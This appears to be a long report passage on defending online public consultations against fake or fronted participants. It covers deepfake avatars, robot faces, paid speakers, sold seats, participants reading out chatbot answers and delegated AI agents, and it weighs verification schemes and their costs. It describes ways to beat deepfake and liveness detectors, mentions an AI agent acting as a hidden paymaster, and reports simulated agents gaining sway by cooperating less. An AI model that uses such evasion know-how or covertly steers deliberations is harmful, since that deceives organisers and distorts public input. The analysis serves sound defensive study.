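A robot's face lacks the signs that can reveal a filmed screen, such as glare and a flat surface. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) considers a humanoid face robot with a real person's features, a cloned voice and software that moves its lips in time with the voice. The camera would film a solid object under real light, and the video would contain no edited pixels.

Chen and Xu did not build such a robot. They ran public video of an existing lip-syncing robot, whose face is plainly not human, through six deepfake detectors, each set to flag 5% of real faces in a standard collection. Three detectors flagged 97% to 100% of the robot frames, one flagged 47%, and two flagged fewer than 7%. Moderate JPEG compression cut one detector's rate from almost 100% to 33%.

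When only the face was visible, three of the six programs gave the filmed robot a higher fake score than a computer-generated video of the same robot. A program that recognised synthetic video would have given the computer-generated one the higher score.

They also tried three liveness models. One flagged every frame of the physical robot, but also 14% of the frames of real people whose video had gone through the same processing. The other two missed the robot completely in the one direct recording.

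Chen and Xu conclude that software catches today's robots because the robots' faces don't look human. They expect more realistic robots to score closer to people and to pass gesture challenges, since a real hand in front of a solid face looks right. They expect checks for signs of life, such as blood flow, to remain more reliable. They have tested none of these predictions, and the last requires a check that actually measures a pulse, which Harraq's classifiers did not. The data came from one robot speaking three sentences.

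The table sets the three routes against the defences.

| False participant | Deepfake detector | Test for injection | Signed camera | Presentation-attack check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar through a virtual camera | May find traces | May catch it | Stops it | Outside the standard test |
| Avatar on a screen, filmed by a genuine phone | May find traces, but refilming can blur them | Finds nothing | Valid signature | The kind of attack it was built for |
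| Realistic face robot | No generated pixels to find | Finds nothing | Valid signature | Untested |

Robots are a poor way to fill many seats because each seat needs its own robotic head. They matter mainly because they limit what any camera could prove.

### Who pays more

An attacker needs one combination of software, face and lighting that works and can then reuse it, while the organiser's check must accept nearly every genuine person on whatever device they own. Attackers can also practise against TwinD, whose code and trained model are public, by running an avatar through it and adjusting the picture until it scores like a real person.

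The organiser has little chance to learn from attacks, because they may never find out which participants were fake. A bank, by contrast, learns which accounts were fraudulent when money goes missing, and can retrain its software on those cases.

Budgets differ just as much. Suppose a laboratory charges $50,000 to test a check against current attacks. A bank that opens a million accounts a year pays five cents per applicant, while a consultation with 500 participants pays $100 per participant. Public bodies would do better to share a tested service than to each commission their own.

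The attacker faces different problems, which experiments on single cues leave out. In a live meeting, the face, voice, timing, conversation, phone number and payment details all have to hold up for hours. A seat obtained by random invitation also allows only one attempt, whereas the man arrested in Murcia allegedly made 38. The attacker also cannot rehearse against a check that the organiser chooses the week before and keeps private.

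Several moderate checks can therefore do better than one good one. Suppose each of three checks catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 3% of genuine people. One check alone would flag eight of the ten fakes and about 15 of the 490 genuine participants. If the errors are independent and the organiser acts only when somebody fails at least two checks, the three together would flag about nine fakes and one or two genuine people.

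As with repeated gesture checks, the three programs' errors will not be independent if they all analyse the picture. A check that uses another channel is much closer to independent. Xavier makes this argument for confirming a request through a separate channel, because the attacker then has to control both at once. For a consultation, that could mean ringing the invited number during the meeting and asking the person who answers to wave at the camera.

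Layers of checks also raise the price of a false seat. Fifty avatars cost about $1,350 for a three-hour session. Giving each one a $200 phone with a signing app raises the total to $11,350, although the attacker can resell the phones. A company with millions at stake could still afford that, but a student with a grudge probably could not. Each added layer can also fail in front of witnesses. If every false seat had a 5% chance of a visible failure, an attacker with fifty seats would have a 92% chance of at least one, compared with about 10% for an attacker with two.

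## Real people who speak for an AI or a paymaster

Even if the camera checks all worked perfectly, the organiser would know that a living person sat in every seat and, if the software also compared faces, that nobody sat in two, but not whose opinions those people were giving. A participant can become a human front by reading out a chatbot's answers or arguing a line for money, or can hand the seat to somebody else, and the camera still films a real face.

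### Reading out an assistant's answers

Employers have seen this in job interviews for several years. In Fortune (2024), the recruiter Riece Keck described watching where applicants looked and whether they paused before replying, because many seemed to be using language models as teleprompters. Other employers noticed applicants typing in the question or mispronouncing words as they read.

A glance away from the camera is among the signs that used to give job applicants away in video interviews, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Such signs are less useful now. Interview assistants transcribe the question, generate an answer and display it on a phone, a second screen or a transparent layer over the call, according to Built In, a site for technology workers. The layer stays hidden even when the applicant shares their screen.

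Nobody has a reliable count of how often this happens. Fabric, which sells interviewing software, flagged 38.5% of candidates across 19,368 interviews conducted by AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Are your job candidates using AI in video interviews?*. A flag is not proof, and Fabric profits when employers worry about the problem. Built In cites a 2025 survey by Blind, an anonymous network for professionals, in which 20% of US workers said they had secretly used AI in interviews. The rate would probably be lower in a consultation, where participants have no job to win.

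The best evidence on paid research participants comes from written studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and also worked on Prolific, which supplies paid participants. They matched these people's ChatGPT histories to the studies they had completed. ChatGPT had helped 68% of them with at least one study, but it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and that share had not risen in more than three years. The researchers could not see the final submissions and did not collect histories from other AI services, which most of the 408 also used.

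In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference, so some people submitted a chatbot's opinion as their own. Just 21 of the 408 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Prolific could identify such people from their record over many studies, but a consultation organiser who meets each participant once has no such record.

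### Honest help

An assistant can also help people take part who would otherwise stay silent. A participant with a speech impairment may need software to speak at all. A nervous one may want help putting three rough sentences in order, and one working in a second language may think in Vietnamese and ask for the English. What they say is still their own, as is the letter about gas heaters that a resident lets a program draft.

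Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) take a stricter position in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. Their organisation, DemocracyNext, promotes citizens' assemblies, and they want technology to strengthen people's ability to deliberate. They favour live translation, captions, and private prompts about the experience or value behind a struggling speaker's view. They object to software that turns a rough idea into a polished argument for participants to present as their own, because participants then miss the practice of giving reasons.

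That is a good objection if the purpose is civic education. If the organiser wants to know what the public thinks, help with wording does little harm. The more serious case is a participant who had no view until the assistant supplied one, but even that is not clear-cut, since the organiser's briefing also gives people views. A workable rule would allow help with language and ask participants not to take their positions from a chatbot during the discussion. If the organiser provides translation and captions, fewer people need their own tools, and it becomes easier to question a participant who has a second window open.

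### Speakers with a paymaster

In October 2017 and February 2018, the New Orleans City Council held meetings on a $210 million gas power plant that the utility company Entergy wanted to build. Dozens of the plant's supporters at the meetings had been paid $60 to attend or $200 to deliver a prewritten speech, and some were professional actors, according to The Lens' *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018). The campaign cost $55,000.

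Entergy had hired a public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, which hired a company called Crowds on Demand. Poynter (2018) reported that Entergy had asked for 75 supporters and ten speakers at the first meeting, and that a recruiter gave the paid speakers their talking points. Entergy said it had not authorised the payments. The council's investigators concluded that Entergy knew or should have known about them, and the council fined the company $5 million, according to the Energy and Policy Institute's *Entergy Leaves Questions Unanswered in Paid Actor Scandal*. The council had approved the plant by then.

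Everyone in orange was a living person holding one seat, so a perfect liveness check would have admitted all of them. The council did not expose the scheme that night, and reporters did so later. The paymaster could also be an AI agent. Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people for tasks through an online marketplace built for the purpose.

Being paid to speak is not deceptive in itself. Organisers pay participants, and a trade union official who believes in the union's position and mentions the job misleads nobody. Speakers deceive when they hide their employer or invent a personal experience to go with the script. The Los Angeles City Clerk's *Speaker Request List* (2026), used for council meetings, has columns for whom a speaker represents and whether the speaker is paid, but filling them in is optional. A compulsory question, like the one in the UK vaping consultation,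 would at least make hiding an employer a lie, which would give the organiser grounds to strike out the answers.

A lottery makes the New Orleans method much harder, because Crowds on Demand could not choose who was invited and would have to find people who already had invitations.

### Lending and selling a place

Researchers who run paid focus groups already find people taking places meant for others. *Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research* (Harden, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes two American health studies that paid participants $50. In Los Angeles, several participants refused to turn on their cameras, and when staff insisted, they either left or showed a blank screen. Some would only type in the chat, and staff ended a session early because the answers matched web pages word for word or looked AI-generated. The researchers also warn that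 genuine participants may pass their meeting link to uninvited people.

Estimates of how common impostors are vary so widely that they are nearly useless. *Imposter Participants in Online Nursing Research* (Gray, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the fraudulent share of a study's sample ranged from 3% to 94%. The review covered only studies whose researchers described how they handled the problem, so it probably overstates the typical rate. Most of these impostors seem to want the participation fee, so they would add noise to a consultation more than they would push it in one direction.

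A camera requirement would have stopped much of this, but someone who has passed an identity check can still lend or sell the verified account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that people on Facebook trade verified European accounts used for AI-training work. Some owners keep the account, hire a worker in a poorer country to do the tasks and split the wage. Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* describes companies that rent LinkedIn profiles from people whose identity LinkedIn has verified.

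TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that sells identity checks, reported that 25% of gig workers in a survey, such as delivery drivers, said they had rented out an account and 20% said they had sold one (press release, Mammoth Times, 2026). Business Insider's *Nearly half of gig workers sell or share accounts* noted that the sample of 1,012 included people who had recently left gig work or were about to start. A buyer can earn a living from a gig account, which makes it worth more than a seat at one meeting, so these figures show only that many people will share a verified identity for money.

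A buyer could exploit the lottery by paying invited people to pass on their seats. In Taiwan, about 198,000 of the 200,000 people who received an invitation by text message did not reply. Suppose a buyer persuaded one in a thousand of them to sign up and hand over any seat they won. That would add 198 replies to the 1,760 genuine ones, and if the organisers treated all replies alike, the buyer would get about 44 of the 436 seats. At $200 for each seat awarded, the buyer would pay less than $9,000. An attacker who instead controlled 10,000 phone numbers would have got only 16 seats.

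A buyer would struggle to recruit invitees in secret. Nobody outside the ministry knows who received a text, so the buyer would have to advertise, and one recipient who reported the advertisement could ruin the scheme. Approaching only friends and employees would be safer, but few of them would have been invited.

Comparing each face with the invited person's photograph during the meeting would reveal that someone else had taken an invitee's place, but not that an invitee was reading out what the buyer sent. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, has the same limit.

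### Agents that take part openly

Some researchers think people should be able to send an AI agent to a deliberation, provided everybody knows. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where this happens. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It then joins discussions on its own when it judges that it knows enough, or interviews the user again about a particular topic. Each agent submits an opinion, may propose a group statement and ranks the available statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. Users can correct anything their agent wrote, and the site emails them weekly about one action that may have misrepresented them.

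By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while the 33 that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, a small sample. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The model's own habits seem to override some of what it knows about the person.

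Users rarely noticed or minded. Of the 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, eight had ever revised one.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, ran a larger test in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics, using three methods in random order. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed the person and spoke for them. In the last, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

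The main argument for delegation is that an agent could join many more consultations than its owner has time for, including technical ones that would require training. It could also work with confidential information that a company or government would not show to the public. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

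The main objection is that deliberation is worth having because people listen and may change their minds. An agent that faithfully argues for what its owner thought last month can't do that for them. Chwalisz and colleagues make this argument, as do Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *Position*, who say that empathy and changed preferences require people to take part themselves.

The evidence so far gives the objection modest support. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. The gap is small, and the comparison is a weak test because the direct discussion involved no other humans. The experiment also had no group that simply filled in the budget twice, so part of both shifts may come from people answering inconsistently. Low and colleagues list as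 an open question whether delegated deliberation can change the users who are absent from it.

Open agents therefore look useful for collecting opinions widely, but they look like a poor substitute for a deliberative poll because their owners never hear each other. A consultation can use both if it publishes the results separately. The results are no longer separate if a poll participant reads their agent's words into a webcam.

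### What could give a front away

Follow-up questions are an obvious test. In *The Right to Have a Family* (2026), a study of fertility care in rural Queensland, researchers identified three impostors partly because they described local services and places wrongly. But an AI assistant listening to the call could give a real person the correct names, as it could for an avatar, and an actor can improvise. Many honest people hold opinions they can't defend when pressed, especially in a second language. The pauses and typing sounds that made one interviewer suspicious in *Evaluating the Problem of Fraudulent Participants in Health Care Research* could equally come from someone taking notes.

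Staff can also compare what people say with what they wrote. In an online focus group for *Too little, too late*, a study of young adults with migraine, researchers judged two of the three participants to be impostors because their introductions did not match their forms. Harden and colleagues made the same comparison with people who had reported a genetic test in the survey and denied it in the group. In a deliberation this works only for facts such as age, town or job, because opinions are supposed to change. It can expose someone who has taken an invitee's place, but not a genuine invitee who argues for a client, because the facts on that person's form are true. Honest participants will also fail the check if they misread a question or have moved house since filling in the form.

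A third clue is the same phrasing in several rooms, which an organiser could find by searching the transcripts. This could work, since the paid speakers in New Orleans had a script. But people who have read the same briefing repeat its phrases, and members of the same campaign share its slogans. The agents with identical opening words belonged to different people and had no common plan, so honest participants who each asked a chatbot for help could also appear to be conspiring. A shared anecdote is better evidence than shared vocabulary. If four people in four rooms each say that their sister lost the same job to the same software, the organiser has good reason to telephone them.

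Cultural knowledge is the riskiest clue. Staff at the South Dakota site of Harden's study grew suspicious of emails that said "I identify as American Indian", because local people usually name their tribe. Their suspicion may well have been right for those emails, many of which were copies of each other, but the same test used alone would also reject a genuine member who grew up elsewhere. Gray and colleagues treat every such sign as a reason to investigate and never as proof. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* reports suspicions about seven people in two focus groups, and it likewise rejects excluding anyone merely for lacking a camera or asking about the fee.

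### What a few speakers can do in a room of ten

A prepared speaker has more effect than a survey answer if other people in the room change their minds. Suppose a deliberative poll puts 500 people in 50 rooms, and ten of them are fronts, each in a separate room, who change their own answers between the two surveys. If each also wins over *m* of the nine others in the room, the measured change is 10(1 + *m*)/500, which is two percentage points with no converts, four with one per room and six with two. By comparison, ten extra forms would have been less than 0.04% of the 27,921 that officials accepted in the UK vaping consultation.

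It is uncertain whether a prepared speaker would win even one convert. No published experiment seems to have planted paid speakers in a deliberative poll and measured the effect. The nearest evidence is a simulation by Anthis and colleagues of nearly 6,000 discussions among AI agents. An agent pulled the group's budget closer to its owner's wishes when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. People may react differently, and a stubborn stranger with a script could easily put them off.

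The format limits some of these advantages. Turns of 45 seconds keep speeches short, although a front can keep rejoining the queue while quieter members say nothing. If ten fronts are randomly assigned among 50 rooms, at least two will probably share a room, but the chance that three do is only about 3%. Letting participants choose their own rooms would remove that protection.

Some of the influence may also be legitimate. If a paid speaker makes a sound argument that nobody else had thought of, the people it persuades have a good reason for their new view. But they have no chance to discount the argument because of the payment, and the other side may have had no paid speaker.

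An organiser who identifies the fronts afterwards can delete their ten answers but not their effect on the 90 other people in their rooms. Because people were assigned to rooms at random, the organiser can roughly check for that effect by comparing opinion in those ten rooms with opinion in the other 40. If support is near half, chance alone can produce a gap of about 11 points, as large as if each front had converted one person. A smaller effect would probably go undetected, so the organiser should also publish the result without those ten rooms.

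## Other ways to verify participants and what they cost

Organizers can also verify participants using an address, a document, a secret stored on a phone, the word of somebody already admitted, or a visit in person. None of these methods shows that participants give their own views, but several are better than live video at showing that each person was invited and holds only one seat. Their prices are easiest to compare for a meeting of a fixed size, such as 500 people.

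### Posted invitations with a one-time code

In the 2021 census in England and Wales, the statistics office posted each household a 16-character code that opened its online form. The organiser of a consultation can similarly draw home addresses at random, print a different code on each letter, and let each code open one sign-up form. On the day of the consultation, the participant logs in to the account created with that code.

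A code posted to an address the organiser selected is some evidence of eligibility, because somebody received it there, and of uniqueness, because it works only once. It is not evidence of presence or authorship.

Guessing is easy to prevent by making the codes longer. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion possible codes of eight characters. If 40,000 are valid, an attacker who makes a million guesses has about a 4% chance of finding one. With twelve characters, the chance falls to about one in 29 million.

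The weakness of a posted code is that it goes to an address rather than a person, so anyone in a shared flat could use it, and a landlord might open a former tenant's letter. Recipients can also sell their codes, just as they can sell a seat. Even so, addresses are harder to collect than phone numbers. In a country with 10 million homes, an attacker would need about 3,300 letterboxes at occupied homes to control one in 3,000, the share of phone numbers assumed in the Taiwan example.

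Most of the cost is postage. Suppose each letter costs $1.50 to print and post, 5% of recipients reply, and the organiser wants 2,000 replies from which to choose 500 people. That takes 40,000 letters and $60,000, or $120 a seat. At Taiwan's reply rate of 0.88%, it would take about 227,000 letters and cost $682 a seat. A higher reply rate also improves security, because an address that always replies counts for as much as 20 ordinary ones at a 5% rate and 114 at Taiwan's.

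Shortly before the event, the organiser can post a second code to the 500 people it selects, for another $750. This shows that they still receive post at the same address. Homeless people, recent movers and people who do not read the language of the letter are the most likely to miss out.

### Identity documents and government digital identity

In a remote identity check, a participant photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. On the day of the deliberation, staff or software can compare the face on screen with the photo on the document. This helps verify eligibility, and also uniqueness if the organiser accepts each document only once. Democracy Technologies, a publication about digital tools for public participation, rates such services high for authenticity and low for privacy.

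Comparing a document with a selfie costs little. The payments company Stripe charged $1.50 per check when it launched its identity service in 2021, which would come to $750 for 500 people. Handling wrongful rejections would take more effort. At the lowest rejection rate in the US General Services Administration's test, staff would have about 52 cases to resolve in a meeting of 500, which would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each.

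Some people have no usable identity document. A 2021 survey for the British government found that about 2% of electors had no photo ID, and roughly another 2% had only ID on which they were no longer recognisable. At that rate, a meeting of 500 would include about 20 such people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that around 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document.

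Photographs of documents are also fairly easy to fake, as the Murcia case showed. Many passports and some identity cards contain a chip that holds the owner's details and face image, signed with the issuing government's digital key. A phone can read the chip and check the signature, which a forger cannot produce. This proves that the document is genuine, but somebody still has to compare the stored image with the person holding the document.

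With government digital identity, the organiser doesn't need to handle documents. The participant logs in through a state service, which confirms who they are. The European Union wants every member state to offer this through a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds documents such as an identity card, driving licence or disability certificate. Under the EU's rules, a wallet can disclose a single fact, such as the holder's age or country of residence, without the rest of the document. An organiser could therefore learn only that a participant is an adult living in Latvia.

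Member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide an EU digital identity wallet, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements, which may explain why Ozols' assessment was bleaker than Euronews' count. An organiser planning an EU-wide consultation for spring 2027 should not count on wallets. Even after the launch they will be optional, so some participants will need another way to verify themselves.

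A phone app also excludes people without a suitable phone. Pew Research Center surveys have found that about nine in ten American adults own a smartphone, as do somewhat under eight in ten of those aged 65 and over. In a representative meeting of 500 American adults, about 45 would not own one.

Private identity apps carry the extra risk that the supplier may withdraw. Yoti, a British company, stopped offering its digital identity app in Spain on 10 September 2026, after the country's data protection agency fined it €950,000 over biometric data. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that existing users could keep the app but would get no updates, and that an appeal might restore it to the app stores. An organiser who relied on the app for admission would have needed another way to verify anyone who had not yet installed it.

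### Personhood credentials

A wallet or passport check starts from a person's legal identity, which a personhood credential need not reveal. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link a holder's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services cooperate.

Suppose a government office issues the credentials. A woman shows her passport, and the office records that it has issued a credential for that passport. Her phone generates a secret key and a matching public key. The office adds the public key to a list of valid keys but does not record that it is hers.

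When she joins a consultation, her phone combines her secret key *s* with a label *e* for that event to compute *N* = *H*(*s*, *e*). *H* is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but cannot practically be reversed. The phone sends *N* to the platform with a zero-knowledge proof that the sender knows a secret key matching some key on the list, and that *N* was computed from that key and *e*. The proof reveals nothing else.

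The platform checks the proof and whether it has already received *N*. If she applies for a second seat, her phone must produce the same *N*, and the platform rejects the application. The next consultation has a different label, so *N* changes, and the two organisers cannot tell that the same woman attended both. Numbers like *N* are called nullifiers, and they work much like a technique that cryptographers devised to stop people spending a digital coin twice.

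The credential proves uniqueness well but not presence. It shows that somebody has a phone with a valid key, but the phone's owner may have lent it to an avatar's operator. Adler and colleagues warn that "authentication farms" could emerge, in which people pass the check and then hand their account to an AI. They recommend short expiry dates or regular re-authentication, which limit how long a borrowed credential works but do not stop someone from lending it for a weekend.

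The limit of one credential per person also applies separately to each issuer. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single institution controls who can take part online. If an organiser accepts credentials from four issuers, however, one person could hold four seats. Accepting only one issuer prevents this but excludes everyone who does not trust that issuer or cannot enrol with it.

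A credential without a name cannot show that its holder was invited, so the organiser could also require a code sent by post. The code would show that somebody at a chosen address accepted the invitation, and anyone who bought ten codes would need ten credentials to use them all.

For now, few organisers could use the scheme. British Columbia already issues a similar credential, but Adler and colleagues cite another estimate that about 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions. The scheme also assumes that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. The assumption about cryptography needs rechecking as AI systems get better at mathematics, although an attacker who wants fifty seats would find it much easier to borrow credentials than to break the cryptography.

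Personhood credentials could be especially useful for consultations that openly invite AI agents. An organiser could let each person send one agent and count it once without knowing whose it was.

### World ID

World ID is the best-known large-scale attempt to prove that a person is a unique human. Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, developed it. A person visits an Orb, a spherical camera that photographs the face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If none match, the person receives a World ID on their phone.

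Zoom (2026) announced in April 2026 that participants would be able to use World ID in its meetings, and the feature became generally available to business customers in October. The app compares the Orb's photograph stored on the user's phone, a new selfie, and frames from the Zoom call. If they match, a badge appears on the participant's picture. A host can require everyone to pass the check before entering and can request another check during the call.

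The face on the call has to match the face the Orb photographed, so someone who bought a World ID would need a face swap good enough to pass as the seller. An ordinary personhood credential has no such protection. However, the badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). A participant who passed the check on Saturday morning could hand the laptop to someone else at lunch, and the badge would stay active unless the host asked for another check.

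Few people could use Orb verification. Nearly 18 million had enrolled at an Orb by April 2026, under 2% of the billion the company had aimed for, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which cites Business Insider. That is about one person in 460 worldwide, so a random sample of 500 would include about one enrolled person. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the project has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. People in more than 150 countries can now download the app, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

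An organiser could bring Orbs to the participants, but staff would then meet everyone in person and could check their letters and faces without scanning their eyes.

Regulators have repeatedly objected to how the project collects its data:

| Place and date | What the authority decided |
|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | A court upheld the data protection agency's temporary halt |
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | The privacy commissioner ordered the scanning to stop, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" |
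| Bavaria, December 2024 | The regulator ordered the project to erase certain iris data, obtain explicit consent and let users delete their data |
| Kenya, May 2025 | The High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected |
| Philippines, October 2025 | The privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order |

The Spanish agency had cited complaints about minors' data and consent that people could not withdraw, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency's decision* (2024). The Kenyan and Philippine authorities objected that consent was not valid because the project had given people its cryptocurrency for enrolling. The Next Web (2026) reports a related criticism, that recruitment disproportionately targeted lower-income communities. Many organisers of deliberations pay participants, and a fee that depends on an iris scan might well invalidate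 consent for the reason the Kenyan and Philippine authorities gave.

The Bavarian case concerns a conflict between uniqueness and privacy. The project can recognise a returning person only if it keeps some record of everyone who has enrolled. Anyone who could have their record erased could then enrol again. The project's foundation argued that relying on consent would defeat the purpose of the system. It also argued that the codes were not personal data, and said that since May 2024 it had split each code into pieces that it could not recombine.

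The regulator, BayLDA (2024), nevertheless required a way for users to erase their data, and Euronews (2024) reported that World had appealed. The full decision, BayLDA (2025), also reprimands the foundation for storing iris codes as plain text for almost ten months.

A consultation can avoid most of this conflict because it needs to prevent duplicate participation for only a few weeks. The organiser can compare participants' faces with each other, keep the images until it publishes the result, and then delete them. Participants who want their images deleted earlier would give up their seats.

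Consultations on AI have one more reason to be cautious about an identity service whose co-founder runs a leading AI developer. The service would decide who may take part in a consultation about rules for AI developers, and even if it decided fairly, the losing side could easily complain of a conflict of interest.

### Vouching by people already verified

Vouching requires no documents or scanners. The organiser verifies a small group of people by other means, and each of them can then confirm that a newcomer is a real person. Adler and colleagues consider vouching strong evidence that somebody exists but weak evidence that each participant is a different person, because one person can obtain vouches from several social circles, such as a workplace and a church.

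The number of fake participants a dishonest member can admit depends on the rules for vouching. Suppose each member may admit three newcomers, and newcomers may vouch in turn. One dishonest member could admit three fakes, who admit nine more, then 27, then 81, for a total of 120 after four rounds. If only the original members may vouch, the same person can admit only three. If two members must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker needs a second dishonest member to admit any fakes.

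Vouching also works poorly with random invitation, since people chosen by lottery rarely know each other. Democracy Technologies notes that it can exclude people who are new to the network. It is more useful as a fallback. Someone without a passport could bring a signed statement from a doctor, a social worker or a librarian, with a limit on how many people each professional may vouch for. The money cost is then a few minutes of staff time per case. Participants also have to tell the voucher about the consultation, which some may not want to do.

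### Several proofs that rest on one check

An organiser could ask for two of these schemes in case one fails, but this helps much less if both depend on the same earlier check. In Murcia, an impostor could obtain a seemingly strong certificate by passing a video call, so anyone who accepts such a certificate is relying on that call.

Requiring a bank login as well as a certificate makes impersonation much harder only if the checks behind them are independent. If an impostor has a 5% chance of passing each remote video check, only one impostor in 400 would pass two independent checks. But if the bank opened the account because the customer had that certificate, the login adds nothing and the chance is still 5%. It is also close to 5% if the bank ran its own video check and the same face swap would beat both.

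Wallets and personhood credentials can have the same problem. Adler and colleagues note that issuers may build credentials on existing identity documents, and the cryptography protects a credential only after it is issued. Before accepting a credential, an organiser should ask its issuer what the person had to show, to whom, and whether they did so in person. An enrolment at a counter years ago, before face swaps worked in live video, may be better evidence than a video check from last week.

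Two proofs on the same phone are also linked, because anyone who borrows the phone can receive its text messages and, if the owner shares the passcode, open the wallet. A posted code and a passport chip are closer to independent, since an attacker would have to intercept the letter and obtain the addressee's passport.

### Meeting in person

An in-person meeting shows that participants are human, because software cannot physically attend. It also makes it easy to check that nobody is counted twice, since a person can't be in two places at once. Participants can establish this without giving their names by gathering at the same hour in different places and each receiving one token before anyone leaves. Researchers call such events "pseudonym parties", and some vouching systems have used them to choose their first trusted members.

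Organisers of in-person meetings still need to check eligibility, for example with an invitation letter and an identity document. Asking people to put their phones away gives slightly more assurance that their contributions are their own, but it doesn't rule out paid participants, such as the paid supporters who attended meetings in person in New Orleans.

The usual objection is cost. Verhasselt and Paulis (2026), in *Harnessing digital tools for democratic deliberation*, list the size, format and budget of national climate assemblies in Europe. Nine of them have a published budget, which gives these costs per seat:

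| Assembly | Format | Members | Budget | Cost per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2021 | Online | 50 | €20,000 | €400 |
| Denmark, 2020–2021 | Hybrid | 99 | €74,000 | €750 |
| UK, 2020 | Hybrid | 110 | £520,000 | £4,700 |
| Luxembourg, 2022 | Hybrid | 100 | About €1 million | €10,000 |
| Germany, 2021 | Online | 160 | €1.9 million | €11,900 |
| Scotland, 2020–2021 | Online | 105 | €1.4 million | €13,300 |
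| Austria, 2022 | In person | 100 | €2 million | €20,000 |
| France, 2019–2020 | Hybrid | 190 | €5.4 million | €28,400 |
| Sweden, 2024 | Hybrid | 60 | About €3.5 million | €58,300 |

The Swedish figure is twice the next highest and may include costs beyond the meetings. Austria's is the only fully in-person assembly with a budget figure, so the table cannot be used to isolate how much meeting in person adds to the cost. But the online assemblies range from €400 to €13,300 a seat, which suggests length and ambition affect cost more than the venue does. The Finnish jury met on three days in one week, while the French convention ran from October to June.

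If each participant needs $150 for travel, $250 for two hotel nights and $100 for meals, a weekend in person for 500 people would cost $250,000 more than the same meeting online, or $500 a seat. That is small compared with the German or Scottish budget, but it would more than double a cost per seat like Finland's.

The change would be much bigger for an attacker, because avatars at $27 a seat would be useless and fifty false seats would need fifty people willing to spend a weekend in the same building. Paying them $15 an hour for 16 hours would come to $12,000, which a company could easily afford. Keeping all fifty quiet would be harder, as it would be with fifty face-swap performers.

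In-person meetings keep some genuine people away too. Carers, shift workers, people in remote places and people who find travel difficult are less likely to come, even if the organiser pays for childcare and taxis. Online meetings became popular partly because they reach these people.

### Verifying people without telling the organiser who they are

Every scheme that proves eligibility gives somebody a list of names or addresses. A participant who works for an AI company may be unwilling to criticise its safety practices if the organiser, or the government department behind it, could find out who they are. Someone on a temporary visa may be just as unwilling to criticise police use of face recognition. Adler and colleagues note that people may hold back even when a system is anonymous, because they fear their words will be traced to them.

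Postal voting deals with a similar problem, since officials must verify voters without learning how they voted. In many countries the voter puts the ballot in a plain inner envelope and signs the outer one. Officials check the signature, separate the envelopes and only then count the ballots. An organiser can divide the work in the same way, with one body, such as an electoral office, verifying participants and another running the discussion.

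The verifying body draws the sample, posts the invitations, checks documents and pays the participants. It gives each verified person a random token. The discussion platform admits anyone with a valid, unused token. It never receives the names, and the verifying body never receives the surveys or transcripts. The two could still match people to their answers by comparing tokens, voluntarily or under a court order.

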